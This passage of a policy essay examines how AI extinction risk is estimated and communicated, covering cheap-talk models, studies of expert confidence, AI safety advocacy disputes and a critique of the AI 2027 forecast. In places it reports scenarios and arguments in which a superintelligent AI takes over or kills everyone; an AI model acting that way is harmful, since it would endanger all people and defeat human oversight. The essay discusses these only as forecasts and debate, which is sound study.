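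The tournament's results also support them. Months of discussion didn't bring the groups into agreement, short-range accuracy didn't show which forecasters to believe, and reciprocal scoring may have measured familiarity with other forecasters. Anyone who presents the median of such a survey to a minister as a measurement of the risk claims too much.

Governments still need estimates of these risks. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and cost one ten-thousandth of what extinction would destroy. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not it states a number. The rule is worth its cost at both the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert's 3 per cent, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision.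 If the rule cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1 per cent, and the decision would depend on which estimate the government used.

The participants often agreed about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. Mathers, who distrusted the concerned group's arguments, believed that even a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction would justify spending a small part of the world's income on prevention, if the estimate was fairly robust.

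Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the estimate isn't robust, and that the stakes in this calculation are so large that almost any probability will justify almost any expense. The calculation also depends on how much the rule would reduce the risk, and forecasters have even less evidence about that. These objections are strong against expensive or coercive measures but weaker against cheap ones, especially those that would also reduce ordinary harms from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

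CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single number with two. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. In the theory CSET recommends, the lower figure is called belief and the higher one plausibility. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than chance, so a single figure of, say, 5 per cent conceals how little anyone knows.

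Reporting two numbers would be more candid than reporting one, but it wouldn't settle what to do. If belief is close to zero and plausibility is 20 per cent, then for almost any policy, the level of risk that would justify it lies between the two, and officials have to decide how cautious to be. A rule that puts little burden on companies, such as requiring them to report accidents, is easy to defend anywhere in that range. A halt to AI development is harder to defend at the low end, so its supporters have to convince others that the risk is close to 20 per cent.

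## Deciding how much to say in public

An AI researcher who thinks governments should halt the development of more powerful systems has to decide whether to tell them so. Officials may then stop listening to her about smaller measures she also supports, but if she keeps quiet, they may never learn how worried she is. She also has to decide how certain to sound. People in AI safety mostly treat these choices as questions of honesty, but the answers also depend on how audiences respond to a speaker who wants something from them.

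### What a listener can believe

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an expert advising someone whose decision affects them both. Suppose an official must choose a level of precaution between 0 (no rules) and 1 (a complete ban). The adviser knows the official's ideal level, but the official knows only that every level is equally likely to be ideal. The adviser's own ideal is always 0.05 higher than the official's, and the official knows this. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the chosen level and their own ideal.

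The official can't take an exact figure from her at face value. If he did, she would say 0.45 whenever the truth was 0.40, to get the level she wanted. If he responded by subtracting 0.05 from whatever she said, she would add 0.10 instead. Rougher messages can still be credible, but with a bias of 0.05 there can be at most three of them.

| Message | Level that would suit the official | Level he chooses |
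|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The official responds to each message by choosing the middle of its range. If the right level is 0.12, the adviser wants 0.17. Saying "low" gets her 0.067, and saying "medium" gets her 0.3, which is further from what she wants, so she tells the truth. If the right level is 0.133, she wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so she doesn't mind which of the two messages she sends.

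Each range has to be 0.2 longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. If two neighbouring ranges were equally long, an adviser at the border between them would always send the higher message. Lengthening the upper range raises its middle until exaggerating would overshoot the answer she wants. With three ranges, the second must be 0.2 longer than the first and the third 0.4 longer, which leaves 0.4 of the scale to divide into three equal parts of 0.133. A fourth range would have to be 0.6 longer than the first, and the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

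The same arithmetic allows seven messages if her bias is 0.01 but only two if it is 0.1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing she says can inform the official. Even when her bias is small, they can get stuck in a situation where he ignores her, so she has no reason to say anything informative.

A known worrier's most alarming message is her vaguest. "High" covers more than half the scale and "low" less than a seventh, so the official learns most from her when she says there is little to worry about. For a company executive who wants light rules, by contrast, the reassuring messages are the vaguest.

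The adviser gains nothing from her temptation to exaggerate. The official allows for it, so his decisions are right on average but less exact. Her average loss is about 0.018. If she could convince him that she always gave the true figure, it would be 0.0025, about a seventh as much. A reputation for never exaggerating would therefore help her more than any exaggeration, but she can't prove that she deserves one by what she says in a single conversation.

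Real officials have to guess a speaker's bias, and if they overestimate it, they will discount even an honest figure. They may also deal with her for years, and they can check some of her claims, which lets her credibly say more than the model allows.

### How sure to sound

Tetlock suspected that audiences prefer experts who sound sure of themselves. Experiments on courtroom witnesses suggest he was right, as long as nobody catches the expert in a mistake. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), the key witness either was absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness was also wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left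 the victim's room.

The students found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both did. A prosecution witness who was unsure and wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as one who was sure and made no mistake.

With only about 12 students reading each version, this result would be weak on its own. In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unsure one more credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people rely on confidence when they know nothing else about a witness, but judge by calibration once they can see it.

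In the second experiment, a mistake unrelated to the accident changed whom people believed about the accident. Similarly, a campaigner who is certain about what AI will do next year, and turns out to be wrong, might lose her audience's trust in what she says about 2050. If these results carry over, audiences will punish overconfidence about the near future but reward it about the distant future, because nobody can yet show that those predictions are wrong.

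A speaker can also sound confident while admitting that the outcome is uncertain. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons studied advisers' confidence separately from the uncertainty of their advice in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports game that day, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), the advice was always good because it drew on betting markets.

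Participants thought less of advisers who began with "I am not sure, but" than of those who simply gave their prediction. Separately, some advisers named a winner outright, while others expressed uncertainty about the game itself by giving a team a 57 per cent chance, calling it "more likely" to win, or predicting a range for the total points. Participants did not think less of advice that contained a probability or a range, and when they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. However, they disliked "probably" when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

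In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers add a confidence interval to a numerical estimate. In all but one, participants were more likely to replace their own forecast with the adviser's when the adviser gave an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results suggest that a researcher can say "There is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe" without losing authority, provided she doesn't apologise for the number. But the advisers in the sports studies had nothing to gain from being believed, and a 57 per cent chance in a baseball game is familiar. A small chance of an unprecedented disaster is harder to picture, and listeners may suspect that the researcher has something to gain from announcing it.

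News about contested subjects is a closer comparison. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read short news-style texts on topics including climate change and immigration. Some versions gave only a figure, while others added a numerical range or said in words that the figure was uncertain. Numerical ranges lowered trust only slightly, and verbal statements lowered it more. Participants' prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

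Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a numerical range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Earlier studies of environmental health risks found more divided reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. A speaker who gives ranges should therefore expect to lose the trust of a few listeners, but the large recent studies suggest that the average loss of trust is small.

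Leaving out the number is risky too. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay by the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses health officials who warned of a pandemic that never came. If they seemed to imply a 70 per cent chance, they now look alarmist. They would not if they had clearly said that the chance was low but the consequences would be very grave. An AI researcher who says only that she is "terrified" takes the same risk, because each listener will guess what probability she has in mind.

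### Effective and honest

Climate scientists faced this choice before AI researchers did. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider described it to *Discover* magazine as a double ethical bind. He said that, as scientists, he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts and caveats. They also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, and make simplified statements that hardly mention any doubts.

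Schneider thought no formula could resolve the bind, and each scientist had to decide the right balance "between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both." Opponents of climate policy often left out that last sentence and quoted the passage as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate. In the full passage, Schneider describes a temptation and hopes scientists will resist it. Still, he did say "we have to", so his critics had some reason to be uneasy. He later advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer ones that include the caveats.

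Scientists may have understated dangers more often than they have exaggerated them. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with later observations. They found that assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had underestimated some important changes and had overestimated others less often. They suggested that scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that they hold dramatic conclusions to a stricter standard than undramatic ones. Raising a false alarm also embarrasses a scientist more than understating a danger that many of her colleagues understated too.

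AI researchers whose colleagues find talk of extinction eccentric probably feel similar pressure, while those whose colleagues expect catastrophe probably feel the opposite pressure. The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understated the danger. Brysse and colleagues give a reason to look for understatement as well as exaggeration, but evidence from climate science can't show which is more common in another field.

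### Whether silence is lying

A speaker can leave people with a false impression in several ways. Suppose the researcher from the start of the report, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent, appears before a legislative committee. If she tells its members that her estimate is below 1 per cent, she is lying. If they ask whether she is worried and she replies that no existing system could cause a catastrophe, her answer may be true, but it misleads them. If nobody asks and she talks only about computer chips, she is omitting what she believes. If she mentions the 30 per cent in one sentence and spends the rest of the hour on bioweapons, she has disclosed her estimate, but her choice of emphasis hides its importance.

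In 2023 Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour argued that most of these count as lying. On their definition, people lie if they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever their intentions. They had in mind people who wanted work on artificial general intelligence to stop but thought this was politically impossible. Such people supported milder policies in public and kept quiet about a halt, because they feared losing influence if they made an extreme demand. Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain.

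Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said many supporters of these policies privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped, and that there was a more than 10 per cent chance that carrying on would kill everyone. But people whom Leahy and Gabe lobbied kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt.

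Silence can spread this way even if nobody intends it. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers privately want a halt and only 5 say so. An official who relies on public statements will think 5 per cent of the field wants one. Each of the other 55 now has more to lose by speaking, because they would appear to be joining a fringe, even though they would be the majority if they all spoke at once. Leahy and Gabe therefore wanted a norm that people publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters. They accepted that honest people would lose some influence at first, and thought people should be honest even if honesty seemed to make disaster more likely.

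Some of those criticised said they didn't hold the beliefs they were accused of hiding. Christiano, whom the post accused of "the loudest silence", replied in the comments that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He said he usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult, and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter put the risk at about 35 per cent but thought that scaling policies could bring it below 5 per cent if a regulator required them and companies carried them out well. The commenter also doubted that pausing the training of larger models would help much while chip production continued. Someone with views like these may say little about a halt because those views take a long time to explain honestly.

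A third commenter objected to the accusation itself, arguing that nobody should allege bad faith without strong evidence, because people who treat each other's words as moves in a campaign for power can no longer take arguments at face value. Since this objection is about how to conduct a discussion, it does not settle whether officials had received a false impression.

Speaking candidly about risk also gave opponents material to use. Around the same time, a campaign group called Control AI opposed responsible scaling by sending a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. Control AI's website was at first anonymous, and later named a director who also worked at Conjecture. Eric Neyman, who worked at ARC, thought showing the video was probably an attack on Christiano, while others considered it a fair use of his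 public statements. Researchers who saw this may have concluded that it was safer not to give a number.

### Working inside government

A public conversation later in 2023, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, came closer to agreement. In it, habryka, who runs LessWrong, talked with OliviaJ, who had spent about half a year at Conjecture and then moved to Washington. She thought the post was right that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but she disliked its language of lying and cowardice. She had held much the same view as Leahy and Gabe before moving, but working near government had made her more sympathetic to the people they accused.

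She had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and staffers had told her the topic would be poorly received. Explaining how an AI system might take over the world also took a long time, and connecting this to the policy she was recommending took even longer. She was therefore tempted to mention her main fear briefly, then turn to terrorists, bioweapons and cyberattacks, which she also believed were dangers and her listeners already understood.

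OliviaJ thought this would give officials a distorted idea of what she considered important and fail to convey her mood. A typical statement about balancing innovation with safety might contain nothing false, but "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die". An official could repeat the phrase "catastrophic risk" in a press release without realising that the person who suggested it thought there was a real chance of catastrophe within years. But she also said that people who sound grave are sometimes laughed at and dismissed.

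She disliked it when people played down a risk they thought overwhelmingly likely, but was inclined to accept not mentioning extinction in a meeting where the listeners were too far from understanding it. She thought people needn't bring up their affiliations, but should be honest if asked and shouldn't ask others to conceal them. habryka also sympathised with people who found their fears hard to explain, but much less with those who asked friends to hide their connections with effective altruism. OliviaJ had received such requests, which would have made her seem disloyal for answering a simple question truthfully.

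The research on persuasion supports treating concealing an affiliation differently from leaving out a concern. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an official can learn something from a biased adviser because he knows which way she leans and by how much. If she conceals her affiliations, he can't allow for her bias and will misread what she tells him. If he knows she works for a group devoted to preventing extinction, he will be less misled when she doesn't mention extinction in a meeting about chips.

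habryka also criticised Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. By habryka's account, a senator mentioned "apocalyptic risks from AI" and asked Matheny how likely they were and how soon they might come, and Matheny answered that he didn't know. habryka took this for evasion. But a person may honestly have no number to offer, and the previous section described scholars who think nobody should have one.

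Economic theory helps explain why this answer can conceal more than silence does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that in some models, unlike Sobel and Crawford's, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose an official knows that an adviser's estimate of a risk is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent, and that the adviser wants to seem moderate by having as low an estimate as possible. An adviser at 10 per cent will say so. If all the others stayed silent, the official would assume their average, 35 per cent, so advisers at 20 and 30 would do better to speak. Silence would then suggest 45 per cent, so an adviser at 40 would speak too. The official could therefore infer that an adviser who stayed silent was at 50 per cent.

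The official can draw this conclusion only if he knows that the adviser has an estimate. If she might not have one, he can't tell whether silence or "I don't know" means that she has no estimate or that she is withholding a high one. Omission therefore misleads most when the audience doesn't know there is anything to ask about. Leahy and Gabe's case is strongest for statements to the general public, and weaker for a meeting with a specialist who knows the adviser's record and can ask her directly.

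habryka's larger worry was an irrecoverable loss of trust. He imagined officials discovering that a close-knit group with a shared ideology had gained great power in government, and reacting with the paranoia of the McCarthy era because they couldn't tell who belonged to it. He thought the public had a good reason to ask about such connections after the fraud at FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Prominent figures in the Trump administration have since attacked effective altruism in public, so part of this fear came true, although their attacks don't show that greater openness would have prevented it.

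habryka and OliviaJ disagreed about how much harm caution had done. habryka said people in AI governance had spent about five years asking others not to discuss existential risk publicly. One of his explanations was that policy began to move in 2023 only because others ignored this advice and published open letters and articles. He admitted that the release of ChatGPT might explain the change instead. OliviaJ doubted that people could have issued the same warnings earlier without facing the ridicule they feared. The letters and articles appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, so we can't tell from the history which mattered more.

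habryka also accused Conjecture of doing what its leaders now condemned. He said Alfour had tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would harm private diplomacy with the company. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. If habryka's account is right, even committed advocates of candour had found that silence had its uses.

### When the search for influence causes distrust

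Audiences also judge speakers by what they do. Ngo, who had argued in the Manifest dispute that effective altruists' advantage lay in truth-seeking, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. He pointed out that it raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, recruits students, and tries to prevent the release of some research and AI models.

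Ngo thought nobody could achieve much without some of this, and he didn't claim that any of it was wrong. But outsiders can't easily tell people who seek power to prevent a disaster from those who just want power, because both often do the same things. Society has therefore learned to resist attempts to gain power, even when the arguments for them are good. His examples of this resistance were public criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and a movement that promotes faster, open development of AI.

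His argument can be restated in terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, although he doesn't use it. If officials see a group trying to control who gets jobs, grants and access to AI models, they may conclude that its aims differ from theirs by more than they had thought. They will then find its warnings less informative, even if the warnings are accurate and the group has gained access to officials.

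Ngo suggested informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much control over AI, since outsiders are less likely to see these efforts as grabs for power. He also suggested helping competent people into important positions even if they weren't yet worried about AI, because he expected them to take the danger seriously as it became more obvious. Later he added that people who feel it is their job to ensure a good outcome are drawn into trying to control everyone else, and that when this backfires, they become more worried and try to gain more control.

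These remedies depend on the danger becoming obvious in time. Someone who expects no clear warning before a catastrophe has less reason to wait for competent officials to notice it. Ngo also offers examples of backlash without comparing them with cases where a group gained power quietly and met none. He warned that people can easily overestimate the harm done by bad publicity, and that avoiding it can do more harm than the publicity would.

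A later reviewer of the post thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it would be to avoid polarisation. The reviewer believed that almost any issue that becomes prominent in American politics divides people along party lines, whatever its advocates do, so AI safety campaigners must trade public attention against bipartisan support. If this is right, a more modest manner won't protect a well-known movement from polarisation, though it could still affect how much officials believe in private.

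### Saying it bluntly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose to say exactly what its leaders believed. It had spent most of its history on technical research into aligning AI with human purposes. By 2024 it had concluded that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and turned to policy and communication. It aimed to convince the major powers to stop development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. If only a halt would be enough, campaigning for modest rules may lead officials to believe that such rules are sufficient.

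In 2025 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, added the practical argument that listeners respond very differently to someone who seems ashamed of their concerns and someone who presents them as obvious and sensible. He urged people in AI policy to say what they believed, loudly and often. His evidence came largely from his own conversations and from endorsements of his forthcoming book, including some from people outside AI safety. People who responded badly were less likely to endorse the book, so this is weak evidence about audiences in general. But his argument fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of advisers who say they aren't sure.

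*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between easy and hard predictions. They don't claim to know when such a system will arrive or how it would kill people, but they consider the outcome easy to predict, just as someone playing a far stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict losing.

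Several reviewers who also worry about AI thought the arguments fell short of this certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill was disappointed by the book, which he thought relied on a weak analogy between training an AI system and human evolution, and assumed without enough argument that AI would make a sudden leap. He also objected that it treated any misalignment between an AI system's aims and human ones as catastrophic, when a system might have somewhat different aims from its makers without trying to kill them. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, also thought its case depended on an explosion in AI's abilities, and that it did little to show one would happen.

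If Yudkowsky and Soares really are almost certain, they are being candid when they speak bluntly, and the reviewers' complaint is about their reasoning. Quoting a 25 per cent risk to seem reasonable would have been a lie. A reader can respect their openness and still think they are badly calibrated.

People who put the risk at 25 per cent can't honestly claim the book's certainty, however well it sells. They also don't need it to argue for a halt, since Leahy and Gabe demanded one based on a risk they put only at more than 10 per cent. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that such people could state their lower figure just as firmly, although those results come from sports forecasts, which are very different from a warning about extinction.

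A speaker who claims near-certainty can also lose credibility without being proved wrong. The book gives no date, so many years without a catastrophe would not refute it, especially if nobody had yet built a superintelligence. But readers may remember the title's prediction better than its condition. If AI systems become steadily more capable without killing anyone, some readers will decide that Yudkowsky and Soares were confident and wrong. They may then trust the pair's other warnings less, as people in Tenney's experiment came to trust the confident witness less.

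## Publishing a forecast for a wide public: the case of AI 2027

Yudkowsky and Soares gave no date for their prediction, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, put a year in the title of its forecast. It published AI 2027 on its website in April 2025, five months before their book came out. AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, which builds AI agents that speed up its research. The company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. The AI Futures Project published five research appendices and the code for a computer simulation with it.

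Nearly a million people visited the AI 2027 site within weeks. The team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and a video about the scenario drew millions of views. Much of the project's authority came from its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the story's text, launched it with the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. The post recalled a 2021 piece in which Kokotajlo had described the years up to 2026. Alexander thought a reader who missed the date could take the piece for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The forecast was impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a full record of hits and misses, because people are more likely to remember forecasts that turned out well.

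### The year in the title

The authors did not think that 2027 was more likely than not. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the appendix that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, gives several later dates. It defines a superhuman coder as a system that a company could run on 5 per cent of its computing power, with 30 copies for every human research engineer, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

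| Where the date comes from | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|
| The story | March 2027 |
| Lifland's simpler model (median) | August 2027 |
| Lifland's more detailed model (median) | December 2028 |
| Jurkovic's overall judgement (median) | 2028 |
| Lifland's overall judgement (median) | 2030 |
| Overall judgement of forecasters at the company FutureSearch (median) | 2033 |

The FutureSearch forecasters got 2032 from the detailed model. They explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they had added about a year because governments might intervene and AI companies might have setbacks or not prioritize this kind of system.

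Even so, 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the authors' models. The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 10 to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the total first passes 50 per cent, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that nothing will have happened by the end of 2027.

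When the team began drafting in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027, and the team settled on that year for the story. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, but still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The team considered setting the story a year later, but decided that this would take too long and change none of its implications. They mentioned the difference between the story's date and his new median in the first footnote.

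Many readers missed that 2027 was the forecast's likeliest year, not its median. The public remembered the title, which gives the year without its probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, which defends the project, wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had moved it two months before publication. Newspapers including The Guardian later compared the old likeliest year with new medians, and so reported a much larger delay than the forecasters had made to their timelines. The AI Futures Project corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

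### How a time horizon becomes infinite

The simpler model starts from METR's measurements of AI systems' *time horizons*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to a given level. A system with an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. METR found that lowering the required success rate from 80 to 50 per cent made horizons about five times as long.

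In early 2025 the best 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes. The horizons METR measured had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, to allow for the ways METR's tasks are easier than real ones.

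They gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is therefore

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of them, whatever its starting value.

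At 167 working hours a month, 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or 1,000 times the starting horizon. Ten years is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is a time horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve this delays the superhuman coder by only about 8 months, compared with 28 months if the doubling time were constant. The starting point also has little effect. One reader changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still often produced superhuman coders within a few years. On the accelerating curve alone, an AI system starting at 15 nanoseconds would reach a horizon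 of 1.5 months of work only about 15 months later than one starting at 15 minutes, compared with more than 13 years later if the doubling time were constant.

The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. At 5 per cent, Lifland's threshold would be 51 months away, and at 15 per cent it would be 28. The original simulation used a single value of 10 per cent rather than a range.

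Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration because a person who can do a one-day task may lack the planning skills for a two-day one, but someone who can already work alone for a month probably needs few new skills to work alone for two months. Zvi found this obvious for AI systems, which don't age or change careers. He thought that one that could keep going for a year and recover from its own mistakes should be able to keep going for two. This is a plausible argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the right figure is 10 per cent or that the acceleration had begun at 15 minutes.

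These calculations leave out other parts of the simulation, which added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and sped everything up as AI systems began to help with research.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who later found the mistake in the LEAP survey, published a critique of the timelines appendix that was almost as long as the appendix. The physicist had meant to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but examined the code because the video had reached millions of views.

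titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. The authors had given no equation for it and little justification for its exact shape. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months of work. By choosing which points to discount, titotal could draw six curves that arguably fitted the data and that put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

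In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project team said people accused them of relying too much on straight lines. titotal made the opposite objection, that they had bent the line without enough evidence. Even the curve they called exponential bent upwards, because the simulation added the speed-up from AI research to every curve.

The write-up did not always match the code. The detailed model was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also given to human experts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores in the appendix suggested that AI systems would match the best humans in 2026. But instead of the curve's output, the simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand. Jurkovic's range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's ran to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had informed these guesses, and agreed that the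 website should have made this clear.

The S-curve also needed a ceiling, which the authors set at a score of 2, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that moving it by 0.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that every ceiling they had tried was above the human level, so the curve was certain to reach that level eventually. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the result implied that AI systems had almost reached their limit. The authors replied that this was absurd, since known solutions scored twice as high. They were right about that, but they had still chosen their own ceiling by judgement rather than deriving it from the data.

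The most widely seen fault was in the story's chart of rising time horizons. Alexander and Kokotajlo later used versions of the chart to show that new AI systems were keeping up with the forecast, but its line hadn't come from the simulation. The caption said each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10, and the original chart gave the latest system a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland compared the line with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it was not representative of them.

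titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that algorithms were now improving 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding 3 to 30 per cent. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that probably explains this. A multiplier of 1.1 means that AI makes progress 10 per cent faster. They had meant only the part above 1 to grow exponentially, so that a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5 would be 1.87 halfway through. The code had made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gave 3.06. The error had brought the model's median forward by about nine months. The intended formula never falls below 1 however far back one runs it, so it would not have made past progress look so slow.

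### Replies and corrections

Lifland had already changed the model in May, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The new version allowed for diminishing returns to research and put a range around the 10 per cent. The simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the detailed model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The changes appeared on the website in June without an announcement, for which Lifland apologised.

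Lifland replied to titotal for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, promised to fix the graph and offered titotal a $500 reward. He agreed that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary", but thought titotal's alternative less plausible. He mainly argued that nobody has enough data to forecast advanced AI from trends alone, so a forecaster has to include important factors by guesswork or leave them out. He called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to do better. The revised versions still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move his overall median much, then edited this to say that it might. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

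One critic on LessWrong was dissatisfied with this defence. It is useful to know that well-informed people have a hunch and have found functions to match it, but that is a different kind of evidence from a trend they haven't adjusted. A defender of AI 2027 answered that the authors' beliefs had never come from the model, which was used to check that their scenario didn't contradict reasonable assumptions about progress. On this reading, the model supports the claim that 2027 was possible but adds little to the claim that it was likely.

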